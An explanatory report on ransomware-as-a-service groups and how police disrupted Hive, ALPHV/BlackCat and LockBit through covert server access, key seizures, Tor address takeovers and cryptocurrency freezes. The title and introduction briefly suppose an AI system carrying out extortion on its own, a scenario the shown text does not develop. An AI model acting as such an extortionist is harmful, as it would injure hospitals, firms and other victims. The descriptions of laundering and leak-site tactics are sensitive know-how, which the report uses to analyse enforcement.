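# Takedowns, infiltration and cryptocurrency seizures against ransomware groups, and whether they would work against an AI extortionist

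## How a ransomware group works and where it can be attacked

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key that restores them. Criminals have used it against hospitals, schools, city governments and companies of every size. Since about 2021, governments have attacked the criminal groups behind it directly. Authorities have entered the groups' servers, taken their decryption keys, named and arrested their members, and traced, frozen and seized their money. How well this works is disputed. An AI system could also carry out extortion itself, with or without a human owner directing it. It would share only some of a criminal group's weak points, so it helps to know first what a ransomware group consists of.

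### One attack from start to finish

*The Ransomware Playbook and How to Disrupt It* (Smeets, 2025) divides the work of these groups into 11 stages. Federal prosecutors in Florida gave a shorter outline in an October 2025 indictment, reprinted in Frank on Fraud's *Ransomware's Inside Job* (2025). The case is unusual only in who the attackers were. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response, the cleaning up after break-ins, at the security company Sygnia. Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino worked for DigitalMint, which negotiates with ransomware criminals for their victims. In 2023 the three men attacked five American companies using ALPHV BlackCat, a ransomware strain that first appeared in late 2021.

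The men first needed an account. BlackCat's developers recruited and vetted their partners, then gave each one a password-protected website from which to run attacks. Martino allegedly obtained the account, according to CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat*. In return for the software and the extortion site, the men agreed to give BlackCat 20% of any ransom.

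Goldberg then supplied access to a victim's network, according to Information Age's *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks*. Many attackers instead buy access, either from an access broker (a criminal who sells entry to networks that someone has already broken into) or through a loader (malware that infects a machine and then installs other malware).

On 13 May 2023 the men attacked a medical device company in Tampa. Prosecutors said BlackCat attackers usually stole a victim's data, encrypted its servers and left a ransom note directing the victim to a dark web site where the two sides could talk. The men demanded about $10 million from the Tampa company to unlock its data and not publish what they had stolen.

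Most victims at this point hire a negotiator. According to *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024), the negotiator contacts the attackers, checks whether backups or an existing decryption tool could recover the data, bargains over the price and, if the victim decides to pay, buys and sends the cryptocurrency. The Tampa company paid about $1,274,000, roughly an eighth of the demand. Negotiators know how much their clients can pay, and that information is valuable to attackers. In a separate scheme, Martino sold BlackCat attackers the confidential bargaining positions of five of his employer's clients. He received 70 months in prison in July 2026, and investigators have seized $10 million of his assets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

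BlackCat would give the victim a Bitcoin or Monero address for the payment. A 20% share of the Tampa ransom comes to about $255,000 for the people who ran BlackCat and leaves a little over $1 million, which the three attackers split. Goldberg allegedly told FBI agents that he got $200,000, well short of an even third. The recipients then launder the payment by breaking it into pieces and passing them through many addresses to hide where they came from. Finally, they cash out by exchanging the pieces for ordinary money.

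The other four victims paid nothing. One was a doctor's office in California, from which the men had demanded $5 million, and they caused a leak of its patients' data, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. The gang still took in more than a million dollars. This one case is weak evidence about the average attacker, but a business this profitable can survive many failed attacks, and any effort to wear it down has to account for that.

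### Operators and affiliates

BlackCat used a model called ransomware-as-a-service. In this model, operators run the service, its servers and its brand. Court documents also call them developers or administrators. Affiliates break into victims' systems using the operators' software and share the ransom with the operators. Goldberg, Martin and Martino were affiliates. Rijnders (2025) of the Dutch National Police judges in *Demystifying the Playboy RaaS* that almost every group now works this way.

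Affiliates usually get most of the ransom. Cable and colleagues cite earlier work that found LockBit's operators taking 20% and its affiliates 80%. At Conti, another large group, the operators' share varied between 5% and 40% but was mostly 20%. In Cable and colleagues' own public dataset of about $900 million in likely ransom payments, rates differ by ransomware family, and affiliates keep a larger percentage as ransoms grow.

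Affiliates also move between groups depending on the commission and which services are available, so if police destroy one brand, its affiliates can sign up with a rival. A service that loses a few affiliates to arrest still has its software and servers, and can recruit others.

The software itself is also worth less than one might expect. In January 2025 the Dutch police received a tip about a rented server in the Netherlands, took control of it with the hosting company's help, and found the tools of a new service called Playboy. Rijnders concluded that parts of them probably came from the source code of Babuk, an older strain whose code had leaked a few years before and which many other criminals have reused. A group that loses its code can therefore replace it easily, but would find it much harder to replace its store of victims' keys, its reputation among affiliates or a wallet full of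 ransom.

### Why the victim needs the criminals' key

The Playboy tools show how encryption makes a victim dependent on a secret held elsewhere. The operator first generates a matched pair of very large numbers. One, the public key, goes into the encryptor, the program that runs on the victim's machines, and the other goes into the decryptor, the program a victim receives after paying. For each file, the encryptor generates a new random secret and combines it with the public key to produce the key that scrambles the file. It leaves at the end of the file only a value from which the decryptor can recompute that key.

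The public key can lock files but cannot unlock them. Unlocking them requires a private key that was never on the victim's disks, so even the best analysts cannot find it by studying the encryptor, and at 32 bytes it is far too long to guess. Criminals do sometimes make programming mistakes that let analysts recover files anyway, and No More Ransom, a project founded by the Dutch police, Europol and two security companies, gives away decryption tools where any exist. If the encryption is sound, the victim must either restore its files from backups or get the key from the criminals.

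The same design can help the police undo attacks. One secret restores everything that an attack encrypted, and it comes from the operators, who build the software for all their affiliates. If the operators keep these secrets together on a server, anyone who copies them can restore many victims' data at once. The FBI did this against BlackCat and another group, Hive.

In ransomware cases, "key" can mean two different things. A decryption key is the secret value that restores a victim's files, while a private key is the secret number that lets its holder spend the cryptocurrency at a particular address. The two are not interchangeable, so investigators can hold many decryption keys and still be unable to recover any of the ransom.

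### The leak site, the control panel and Tor

Victims with backups can restore encrypted data without paying, so criminals turned to double extortion, in which they steal a copy of the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it if the victim doesn't pay. Attackers tried this on the city of Baltimore in 2019. Only one major group was stealing data for this purpose at the start of 2020, but at least 17 others were doing so by the end of the year, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Combating Ransomware* (2021). Analysts at Google Cloud expect that falling profits in 2026 could push some attackers towards more data-theft extortion and more aggressive tactics.

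Double extortion led ransomware groups to run a second website, a public leak site where they publish the names and data of victims who refuse to pay. The other site is a private control panel, where affiliates log in to build the malware for each attack, manage their victims and negotiate. Groups differ in how much of this they offer, and some have little more than a leak site. A fully equipped panel is convenient for the criminals but also puts them at risk, because it gathers records of victims, payments and partners in one place.

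Both sites usually run on Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom. It passes each connection through a series of relays run by volunteers, so no single relay has the addresses of both ends. Visitors connect to a website inside the network through a relay in the middle and never learn the server's internet address. An investigator can therefore read a leak site without knowing which country its server is in.

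Tor hides the server's location but doesn't otherwise protect it. Its web software may have flaws, and its administrators can lose their passwords. Someone who logs in with an affiliate's password sees what that affiliate would see, wherever the server is. The machine also sits in a building that belongs to someone, often a company that rents out servers by the month. When its location comes out, through a tip or a careless setting, the police of that country can go to the hosting company, as the Dutch did with Playboy.

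### From arrests to disruption

Before 2021, the standard response to ransomware was to find and arrest the culprits, as with any other crime, and it was not working. In early 2021 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, convened the Ransomware Task Force, a group of more than 60 experts from software and security companies, government agencies, non-profits and universities, who spent three months on a plan. They wrote that the criminals operated with "near-impunity" because most of them lived in safe havens, countries unable or unwilling to prosecute them. The task force put ransoms for 2020 at nearly $350 million, four times the year before. That figure was far too low. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis later raised its estimate for the year to $905 million, according to Cable and colleagues.

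The task force proposed 48 actions. Many dealt with preparing victims, but it also called for a sustained campaign against the ransomware business itself, using diplomacy, economic pressure, technical cyber operations and intelligence alongside police work. If the culprit was out of reach, governments could still go after his payment channels and servers. Earlier operations of this kind included the January 2021 disruption of Emotet, a network of infected machines that ransomware criminals relied on, but the task force regarded them as isolated successes.

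Its members thought that full implementation could bring the number of attacks down within a year, but they had little evidence for this. There had not yet been enough ransomware disruptions to measure their effect, so the members argued from the structure of the business and the precedent of mafia prosecutions. They also could not agree on whether to ban ransom payments. Two attacks then made their case much more persuasive. Within weeks, criminals hit Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, and in July an attack through the software company Kaseya spread to its customers' customers.

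Arrests continued. Goldberg and Martin, who lived in Georgia and Texas, were each sentenced to four years in spring 2026, after the FBI had followed Goldberg through ten countries. Disruption became the main tool against people the police could not arrest.

### Five points of attack

The parts described so far give the authorities five places to attack. The table mostly follows American law, and other countries have equivalents.

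| Point of attack | Who acts | With what legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers: access brokers, loaders, hosting companies | Police; hosting, telecoms and security companies; treasuries | Warrants and charges; a host's own terms of service; sanctions |
| Servers: leak site, control panel, storage | Police and prosecutors, often with the host's help; cyber commands and intelligence agencies | Search and seizure orders where the machine stands; for military operations, authority from the government rather than a court |
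| Decryption keys | Police, with security companies that build recovery tools | The same search powers that cover the server |
| People: operators, affiliates, launderers | Police, prosecutors, treasuries, foreign ministries | Charges of extortion (up to 20 years) and computer damage (up to 10); arrest and extradition; sanctions |
| Money | Prosecutors, treasuries, cryptocurrency exchanges, blockchain analysis companies | A freeze request to the exchange, then a seizure order; forfeiture; money-laundering rules |

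The table may understate how much private companies can do, though they are sometimes unsure of their legal position. A hosting company that learns a customer is attacking others from its servers can usually close the account. The task force warned that a telecoms company might face legal liability for blocking malicious traffic that passes through its network.

Each point of attack has limits. According to INTERPOL's *Counter Ransomware Interventions 2024* (2024), a comparison prepared with the Australian government, seizing servers may stop criminals from publishing stolen data and may yield decryption keys. But such operations can take a long time and are unlikely to help a victim in the middle of an attack. Keys cannot undo a theft of data. Criminals who lose a supplier quickly find another, and rules against paying may encourage groups to sell what they steal or use it for further break-ins.

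Recovering a ransom depends mostly on speed. American investigators can write to an exchange and ask it to freeze the ransom as the proceeds of crime, then follow up with a seizure order from the Department of Justice, but this works only if the letter arrives before the group moves the coins. Forfeiture after a conviction is slower but can cover more property. If a defendant has hidden the proceeds, passed them to someone else or mixed them with other funds, the government can claim other things the defendant owns, known as substitute property. This requires a defendant who is in custody and has other assets.

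## Secret access to a group's servers: the FBI inside Hive and ALPHV

Hive, a ransomware-as-a-service group, began its attacks in June 2021 and took more than $100 million in ransoms in its first year. By early 2023 it had hit more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries, including hospitals, school districts and law firms. From late July 2022 until January 2023 the FBI had secret access to Hive's systems and gave victims the keys to their files while the group kept operating. The FBI then shut Hive down, and it never came back. In December 2023 the FBI tried something similar against ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, whose affiliates had attacked the Tampa medical device company earlier that year, but ALPHV had its website back the same day.

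### One database behind four websites

An FBI agent's affidavit, published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), described four Tor sites that Hive ran: separate panels for administrators, affiliates and victims, and the public leak site. All four used a single database on a separate server that outsiders could not reach.

After breaking into a network, an affiliate opened a record for the victim in the affiliate panel and downloaded the ransomware there. He used the same record to follow the negotiation and to click a "pay out" button for his 80% of the ransom. The ransom note gave the victim a login to the victim panel, which Hive called its "Sales Department". There the victim could negotiate, see proof of the theft and, after paying, collect a decryption key. The ransomware made a different key for each victim. Anyone who could read the database therefore had a list of the victims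 and the keys to decrypt their files.

### Getting in and handing out keys

The officials who announced the operation only outlined how the FBI got in. According to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023), Merrick Garland, then attorney general, described three steps: victims cooperated with investigators, investigators used warrants and court orders to enter the system and hide there, and agents seized the servers. FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau's Tampa office had gained lasting, secret access to the control panel in July 2022. He mentioned technical skill and human sources but did not say which had provided the access.

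Bryan Smith, who ran the FBI's cybercriminal operations section, said in an interview for The Record's *Knocking down Hive* (2023) that the Tampa team did not know whether its access would last an hour, a day or a week. It therefore began working at once on keys for all of Hive's existing victims. When the access lasted, the team moved on to keys for new victims as affiliates attacked them.

The agent wrote in the affidavit that the FBI obtained the keys from Hive's database, but Smith said that the team operated like an affiliate and created the decryptors itself. He also agreed with the interviewer that the FBI had not pulled them out of Hive. The two may have been describing the same process, since a victim needs both a key and a program that applies it, and affiliates presumably produced such programs through the panel. Either way, the FBI relied on Hive's own system and did not have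 to break the encryption.

Agents from field offices then took keys to victims in 48 states, and FBI staff posted abroad reached victims in other countries. Some victims had a key within hours of the encryption. One foreign hospital restored its systems before negotiations began.

In a few cases the FBI was able to help victims before the ransomware encrypted their data. The database held hashes of the malware. A hash is a number computed from a file's contents, and it can identify the file because adding even a single space changes the number completely. When an affiliate had entered a network but not yet encrypted it, the FBI could use the hash to help the victim find and remove the ransomware. One university got the intruders out of its network after an early warning from the FBI.

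By the end the FBI had given more than 300 keys to victims under attack and more than 1,000 to earlier victims. Many of the earlier victims had presumably already paid, rebuilt their systems or given up on the data, although Smith said the keys let them recover some of what they had lost.

### What the $130 million counts

Officials credited the operation with saving victims about $130 million, but they described the figure differently. Wray and Smith spoke of ransom payments that the FBI had prevented, while the Justice Department's press release, reprinted in Schmitz (2023), *Justice Department Thwarts 'Hive' Ransomware Scheme*, referred to "ransom demanded". The affidavit tied the figure to 336 victims who received keys over six months, or about $387,000 each. Garland, in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive*, gave three of the sums, which make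 up about 14% of the total: $5 million for a Texas school district, $3 million for a Louisiana hospital and $10 million for a food services company.

The department did not publish its calculation, but the wording of the press release suggests that officials added up the demands. In that case, the figure is accurate only if every victim would otherwise have paid in full. Many victims refuse to pay, and those who pay usually bargain first. The Tampa company paid about an eighth of what its attackers demanded.

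A rough check gives a much smaller number. *'We hacked the hackers'* (Tucker and Bajak, 2023) cites a US government count of over 1,300 Hive victims and about $100 million in payments up to November 2022, or about $77,000 per victim, including those who paid nothing. At that rate, 336 victims would have paid about $26 million, a fifth of the official figure. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 1,300 already had free keys from the FBI, which lowers the average.

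Smith called the $130 million figure very conservative because it leaves out the cost of lawyers and outside security companies. A key removes only some of those costs, because the victim still has to find out how the intruders got in and clean its network. Officials did not say how many of the 336 victims paid anyway to stop Hive from publishing their stolen data.

### Staying hidden while helping victims

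The FBI risked losing its access every time it gave a victim a key. A victim might talk to a reporter, or an affiliate might wonder why his victims were recovering so quickly. If Hive's administrators had grown suspicious and moved the database, later victims would have got no keys. But holding keys back also does harm, because a hospital or school stays offline while the investigators wait.

In 2021 the FBI had withheld the decryption key for victims of the Kaseya attack for about three weeks while it planned an operation against the group responsible. The delay angered members of Congress. SC Media's *Hive takedown illustrates FBI’s evolution towards victim-recovery efforts* reported that one of those critics, Jim Langevin, praised the Hive operation.

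Smith said that the FBI considers whether releasing a key would expose the investigation or spoil the chance of bringing the criminals to justice. In the Hive case, the number of victims it could help outweighed both concerns. Hive was also an unusually good case for releasing keys early and often, because its database kept supplying keys for new attacks, while a single key to a past attack becomes less useful as the victims rebuild.

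The FBI's access to Hive stayed secret for six months. Wray thanked victims and companies for protecting the secret, but officials did not explain why Hive's administrators noticed nothing. One possible reason is that many victims never pay a ransom, so a victim who stops replying does not look unusual.

Hive continued to attack while the FBI monitored its servers. Its affiliates encrypted a California victim's systems on about 30 December 2022 and a Florida victim's on about 10 January 2023. Even a decryption key provided quickly could not make up for the days of work such victims lost.

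The access also gave the FBI its first good measure of how many victims don't report attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director in its cyber division, said in CyberScoop's *The FBI's Cynthia Kaiser on how the bureau fights ransomware* (2023) that the bureau had always known about under-reporting but could not quantify it. When the FBI compared Hive's list of victims with its own files, it found that only about 20% had come forward.

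### Finding the servers

The FBI could read Hive's database without learning where the machine was, because Tor hid its location. Garland said that agents had found the servers very recently and could not have seized them before then. The servers were in Los Angeles, and the FBI used evidence from court orders to confirm that Hive's administrators had rented them from an American hosting company.

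On 11 January 2023, agents used warrants to obtain copies of two servers in Los Angeles and a smaller virtual one, while Dutch police searched two more in the Netherlands. One Los Angeles server and both Dutch servers held the same set of websites, so the sites could stay online if any one machine was lost. The other Los Angeles server held the database, which investigators recognised because its contents matched what they had been reading since July. The database also held information on Hive's 250 affiliates, and officials said they were mapping the group's members for later prosecutions. On the night of 25 January, agents seized the Los Angeles servers and took control of the Tor sites.

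An expert interviewed by Scientific American offered a different explanation of the timing from Garland's. The expert guessed that Hive had detected the FBI, since agents would otherwise have stayed as long as they reasonably could. The dates fit Garland's account a little better. The FBI was still applying to search the machines at the data centre on 23 January, twelve days after it had copied them, so Hive had apparently not abandoned them. Hive could still have become suspicious in the last few days before the takedown.

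### What became of Hive and its code

The FBI announced no arrests with the takedown. But according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* (2024), Hive posted no new victims afterwards, and the later sale of its source code and infrastructure marked the end of the group.

Hunters International appeared in October 2023 with ransomware that shared much of Hive's code. Security researchers suspected that Hive had returned under a new name, but Hunters International denied this and said it had bought the code. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, and the group had a good reason to make it, since few affiliates would want to join an operation that the FBI had already infiltrated. Hunters International grew quickly, from 15 victims in March 2024 to 25 in April by Intel 471's count.

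In July 2025 Hunters International announced that it was closing and offered its victims free decryption tools. A few months earlier, the security company Group-IB had reported that the group's operators had started a new project, World Leaks, which steals data without encrypting anything. If that is right, the operators, who had inherited Hive's code, stopped using encryption. Criminals who only steal data have no decryption keys, so police inside their servers would have nothing comparable to the keys that the FBI gave Hive's victims. The Hive operation was probably at most one reason for the change, because the operators had also complained that ransomware was becoming less profitable.

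### An informant among ALPHV's affiliates

Intel 471 ranked ALPHV as the second most damaging ransomware group of 2023, after LockBit. The FBI infiltrated it with an informant's help, and an agent described how in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023).

ALPHV advertised for affiliates on a public forum, and the informant replied. A member of the group questioned him to test his knowledge of breaking into networks, was satisfied with his answers and sent him a login for the affiliate panel. The FBI then obtained a warrant and explored the panel. For each victim, the panel showed the full ransom, a discounted ransom and its expiry date, the cryptocurrency addresses for payment and the chat with the victim.

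The agent did not explain how the FBI got from this one login to the rest of the network, writing only that law enforcement had gained visibility into it. By 11 December 2023 the FBI had collected 946 pairs of keys for the Tor sites on which ALPHV negotiated with victims, published stolen data and ran its panels. These keys control web addresses and cannot decrypt a victim's files. The FBI had developed a separate decryption tool, which it had offered to more than 400 victims by the date of the affidavit. The Justice Department put the number at more than 500 when it announced the operation on 19 December, according to The Record's *FBI warrant reveals ‘confidential source’ helped AlphV/Blackcat ransomware takedown*.

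### How two sides can claim one Tor address

On the ordinary internet, a company called a registry records who controls each domain name, and a court can order it to transfer a name. Tor has no registry for its addresses, which end in ".onion". Each address represents a public key, and whoever holds the matching private key controls the address.

A Tor site chooses several relays in the network, called introduction points, to pass on messages from new visitors. It lists them in a short file called a descriptor, signs the file with its private key and uploads it to a directory that many relays maintain together. The signature is the only proof that the site owns its address. A visitor's browser looks up the address in the directory, reads the descriptor and contacts the site through one of the introduction points.

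Police who copy the private key can therefore sign a new descriptor that leads to their own server, where anyone who visits the criminals' address will see a seizure notice. But the criminals still have their copy of the key, so they can take the address back by signing a newer descriptor. The police can then do the same, because the address always leads to the server in the most recent descriptor.

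On 19 December, the FBI put its notice on ALPHV's leak site, the group replaced it with a message that the site had been "unseized", and control of the address switched between them several times. ALPHV meanwhile sent visitors to a new address for which the FBI had no key. Creating a new address is free, but affiliates and victims then have to find it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Warrant by Telephone of Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) shows that the Hive warrant also covered the private keys to that group's Tor sites. In Hive's case, the FBI took the servers as well, and nobody contested control of the addresses. Hive's administrators could probably have rented new machines and started again, as ALPHV did. Their reasons for giving up are not public. They may have feared that the FBI had learned who they were during its long access to the database, or doubted that affiliates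 would trust them again.

### The threat to hospitals and the Change Healthcare ransom

ALPHV's administrator retaliated the same day. In a message on the leak site, he lifted the group's ban on attacking hospitals and nuclear power plants, leaving only the countries of the former Soviet Union off limits, and raised the affiliates' share of each ransom to 90%. In February 2024 the FBI and two other US agencies warned that health care was the most common target among the nearly 70 victims whose data ALPHV had leaked since mid-December. They thought the administrator's message was the likely reason. The message openly encouraged affiliates, though the old ban had never been strict. The FBI agent had already listed medical facilities among ALPHV's victims, and Goldberg's gang had extorted a doctor's office months before the takedown.

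On 21 February 2024 an affiliate known as notchy encrypted the systems of Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the American health system. Pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions, and many hospitals and doctors went weeks without normal payments. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, later told the Senate that he had decided to pay the ransom, which was $22 million in Bitcoin.

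In early March notchy complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept all of it. The administrators then put a copy of the December seizure notice on their own leak site, blamed the police and disappeared, in what criminals call an exit scam.

Under the 90% rate for affiliates, the operators were due $2.2 million of the ransom. They gained another $19.8 million by cheating notchy. To earn that much from their 10% commission, they would have needed almost $200 million in further ransoms. Cheating an affiliate destroys a group's reputation, so it is profitable only if the operators expect to earn little from future ransoms.

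The FBI had made ALPHV's future look worse. Intel 471 counted 63 victims on the group's leak site in the 75 days between the disruption and the group's end, down from 89 in the 75 days before. Its analysts thought the takedown might not have ended ALPHV directly, but that lost revenue and a damaged image almost certainly contributed to the operators' decision to leave. That is plausible but hard to prove, because $22 million might have tempted the operators of a healthy group to leave too. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that police hacking can impede criminal groups at least temporarily, but that there is no standard way to measure its effectiveness. A fair assessment of the ALPHV operation would have to include both the FBI's part in the group's collapse and any attacks on hospitals that the administrator's anger provoked.

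After UnitedHealth paid, notchy said he still had a copy of the stolen data. He allegedly joined RansomHub, a group that had first appeared in February 2024, and in April RansomHub demanded a second ransom for the same data. Intel 471 counted four RansomHub victims in February and 16 in April.

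## Taking over the whole platform: Operation Cronos against LockBit

In February 2024, police from ten countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), took control of LockBit, then the largest ransomware group in the world. LockBit had carried out a quarter of all ransomware attacks in the previous year, according to the NCA's *Operation Cronos*. The police took servers, data and keys, as the FBI had done with Hive. They then ran LockBit's leak site for a week to persuade affiliates and victims that the group's operators could not protect anyone and did not keep their promises. LockBit was back online within days. In late 2026 it was still posting victims, but it was no longer among the ten most active groups.

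### Two years of preparation

LockBit started in late 2019 under the name ABCD, and by 2022 criminals were using it more than any other ransomware. In April 2022 the French authorities asked Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together, to open a case. Eurojust hosted five meetings to prepare the joint action (Eurojust, 2024). Europol, the EU's police agency, held another 27 for investigators, along with four week-long technical sessions. In Britain the operation grew out of work by a regional police unit in south-west England.

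So many meetings were necessary because LockBit's servers were spread across many countries. Police eventually took down 34 servers in eight countries, including Finland, the United States and Australia, according to Eurojust. A French court cannot order a raid on an Australian data centre, and an early raid anywhere would have warned LockBit's administrators to move everything else.

Meanwhile the NCA was secretly inside LockBit's network. The agencies have not explained how it got in. NetSec.News' *LockBit Ransomware Operation Disrupted by Law Enforcement; Decryptor Released* reported that LockBit's administrator and public voice, who called himself LockBitSupp, confirmed the break-in. He blamed his own failure to update PHP, the programming language behind the group's websites. That is plausible, but he would have had good reason to blame old software even if an informant had let the NCA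 in.

The National Crime Agency obtained records on 194 affiliates. They had used the service to build more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims had entered some kind of negotiation, according to the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

### What the police took

On 19 February 2024, visitors to LockBit's leak site found a notice that the National Crime Agency now controlled it. The next day, the agency reported in *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* that it also controlled the panel affiliates used to build and run their attacks, and had the platform's source code.

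It had also taken StealBit, LockBit's own tool for copying data out of a victim's network before encryption. In 12 hours, police seized StealBit's infrastructure in three countries and took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates. The agencies did not say whether Eurojust's total of 34 servers includes those 28. If it does, LockBit ran its own sites and StealBit on about six machines.

The list also included more than 14,000 online accounts. NetSec.News described them as accounts where members kept stolen data, software and tools, while Asokan (2024) wrote in *Binance Restricts 85 LockBit Crypto Wallets* that email providers had closed them. The total may include both storage and email accounts. Police in Poland and Ukraine each arrested a suspected member on the day of the announcement.

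The NCA had more than 1,000 decryption keys at first and more than 2,500 by May. In June the FBI put the number at about 7,000. That is close to the number of attacks that affiliates had built since June 2022, so investigators may have obtained keys to most of them. Victims could send the NCA the identification number from their ransom note to check for a match. Japanese police, the NCA and the FBI also built recovery tools, which No More Ransom offers for free.

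Hive's victims received keys while attacks were still under way. The NCA did not announce doing the same while it had covert access to LockBit, so most LockBit keys probably came too late to save victims the ransom or the cost of rebuilding.

### The unspent bitcoin

In a statement of 23 February, the NCA described some $110 million in bitcoin that it could see but had not frozen. News reports have often wrongly said that Operation Cronos froze this money. The Cyber Express' *Operation Cronos*, for example, had a headline about the freezing of $113 million.

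LockBit's systems contained a list of 30,000 bitcoin addresses. Working with Chainalysis, the NCA found that more than 500 of them were active and had received over $125 million since July 2022. Ilascu's *LockBit ransomware gang has over $110 million in unspent bitcoin* reported that more than 2,200 bitcoins, worth over $110 million, remained unspent. TRM Labs' *UK's NCA, U.S. DOJ, FBI and Europol Disrupt Lockbit Ransomware Group* gave the same amount, based on the company's own tracing. Anyone can read these balances on the public ledger, but none of the agencies claimed to have the private keys needed to move the coins.

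The freeze applied to accounts at exchanges, companies that hold customers' coins and can lock them. Authorities reported freezing more than 200 accounts. The exchange Binance restricted 85 accounts, presumably among those 200, which held hundreds of thousands of dollars in total. Even if those 85 had held $1 million and the rest had held as much on average, the whole freeze would have totaled about $2.4 million, or 2% of the unspent bitcoin. The Australian Federal Police's *International police operation takes down world’s most harmful ransomware criminals* nonetheless described the freeze as stripping the group of "significant profits".

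Separately, the US Treasury identified ten bitcoin and ether addresses when it sanctioned two Russians over LockBit, according to CoinDesk's *U.S. Bans Crypto Addresses Tied to LockBit Ransomware Group From Financial System* (2024). Sanctions bar Americans from dealing with an address, which makes its coins harder to cash out, but the owner can still move them. The agencies announced no seizure of the 2,200 bitcoins.

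### Turning the leak site against its owners

LockBit's operators had worked hard to win affiliates' trust. They let affiliates collect their share of a ransom first, according to TRM Labs, so affiliates had less reason to fear the kind of theft that notchy suffered at ALPHV a few weeks after Cronos. They also paid people to get LockBit tattoos, Trend Micro recounted, and advertised the leader's confidence in his anonymity by offering $1 million to anyone who could identify him.

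Affiliates still had to trust the operators with their secrets, because the panel recorded whom each affiliate had attacked and what they had written to the victims. The police made this trust a main target, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026).

The NCA kept LockBit's leak site running, with much of its old design, because a seizure notice alone would have done little. ALPHV had just shown that a group could replace one within hours and boast about it. On the original site, each victim had a tile with a clock that counted down to the publication of its data. The police filled the tiles with material about LockBit and opened them day by day. Some showed the group's back end, which proved to affiliates that the police had reached far more than the public website. At the end of the week, the NCA took the site down.

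Affiliates who logged in to the panel found a message addressed to them by username. The police wrote that they had details of the affiliate's victims, the money he had extorted and his chats. They told him to thank LockBitSupp and his flawed systems, and said they might be in touch soon. Affiliates who see an ordinary seizure notice can assume that only the operators are in trouble. With the login message, the police threatened each affiliate personally and blamed LockBitSupp, whom affiliates would have to trust if they came back.

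The police also published the list of affiliates on the leak site, so rival services could check a recruit's alias against it. An affiliate could pick a new alias, but he would lose the reputation he had built under the old one.

On one tile, the police promised to reveal who LockBitSupp was. When its countdown ended on 23 February, they gave no name, but wrote that they knew who he was and where he lived, and that he had "engaged" with law enforcement. For affiliates, the suggestion that their leader was talking to the police was arguably worse than a name, because they could neither confirm it nor rule it out. But withholding the name also made the police look as if they were bluffing. On 7 May, they named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the UK, the US and Australia sanctioned him.

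Other disclosures were aimed at victims. The National Crime Agency (NCA) had found that LockBit's servers held data belonging to organisations that had paid. A victim with good backups had no reason to pay if LockBit kept the data anyway. In May the NCA said that LockBit had not routinely deleted data after payment, and that some decryptors it gave paying victims had not worked.

The agency also revealed that LockBitSupp had lied about his response to an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022. He had apologised, provided a free decryptor and announced that he had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed until the takedown, built 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims. This leniency may have reassured other affiliates, but the disclosure gave anyone negotiating for a future victim documented evidence that LockBit had lied.

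According to the NCA's records, 75 of LockBit's 194 affiliates had never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 had negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. Up to 114 people had therefore paid thousands to join and risked prosecution without earning anything.

### Back online with old victims

LockBit put up a new leak site within days and soon threatened to publish files from Fulton County, Georgia. By 29 February, the county and outside security experts were treating the threat as a bluff, according to Krebs on Security. Police had seized the servers behind StealBit, so the group may no longer have had all the files.

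By May the NCA had found that LockBit was padding its new leak site with organisations it had attacked before February and with victims of other ransomware. Groups also use leak sites to advertise to affiliates, who would have taken an empty site as a sign that LockBit was finished.

The NCA counted 69 active affiliates after the takedown, compared with 194 before it, and reported a 73% fall in average monthly attacks in the UK. The affiliate counts are not quite comparable, because the 194 were all the users investigators had identified up to February 2024, including 46 who had never built an attack, while the 69 were those active in the following eleven weeks. Some of the 194 had probably stopped using LockBit long before Cronos, so the operation itself drove off fewer people than it would seem from the counts. The NCA also judged that less skilled affiliates were carrying out the remaining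 attacks, which differences in counting would not explain.

On 30 September 2024 the NCA, the FBI and Europol revived LockBit's old leak site again, with another countdown, as Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* described. The next day they used it to announce several arrests, including that of a suspected LockBit developer whom police had caught on holiday, and a link between LockBit and Evil Corp, an older Russian crime group. Anyone still working with LockBit now knew that investigators were using the data they had taken in February.

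### The 2025 hack of LockBit's panel

Outsiders could check very little of what the NCA published, and the agency wanted to do LockBit as much harm as possible. Some independent evidence emerged in May 2025, after someone hacked LockBit. On 7 May the group's affiliate panels carried the message "Don't do crime", signed "xoxo from Prague", and a copy of the panel's database was circulating online, according to Shittu, in *Hack Exposes Nearly 60,000 Bitcoin Addresses Linked to LockBit Ransomware Group*. The hacker's identity is not public. According to BitDegree, an almost identical message had earlier appeared on the site of another ransomware group, Everest, so one person may have attacked both.

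Someone claiming to represent LockBit admitted the breach but said that the hacker had taken no private keys. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025), a study of the leaked database, fits that claim: it reports public encryption keys but does not list the matching private ones. Unlike the NCA's keys, this leak did not let victims restore their data.

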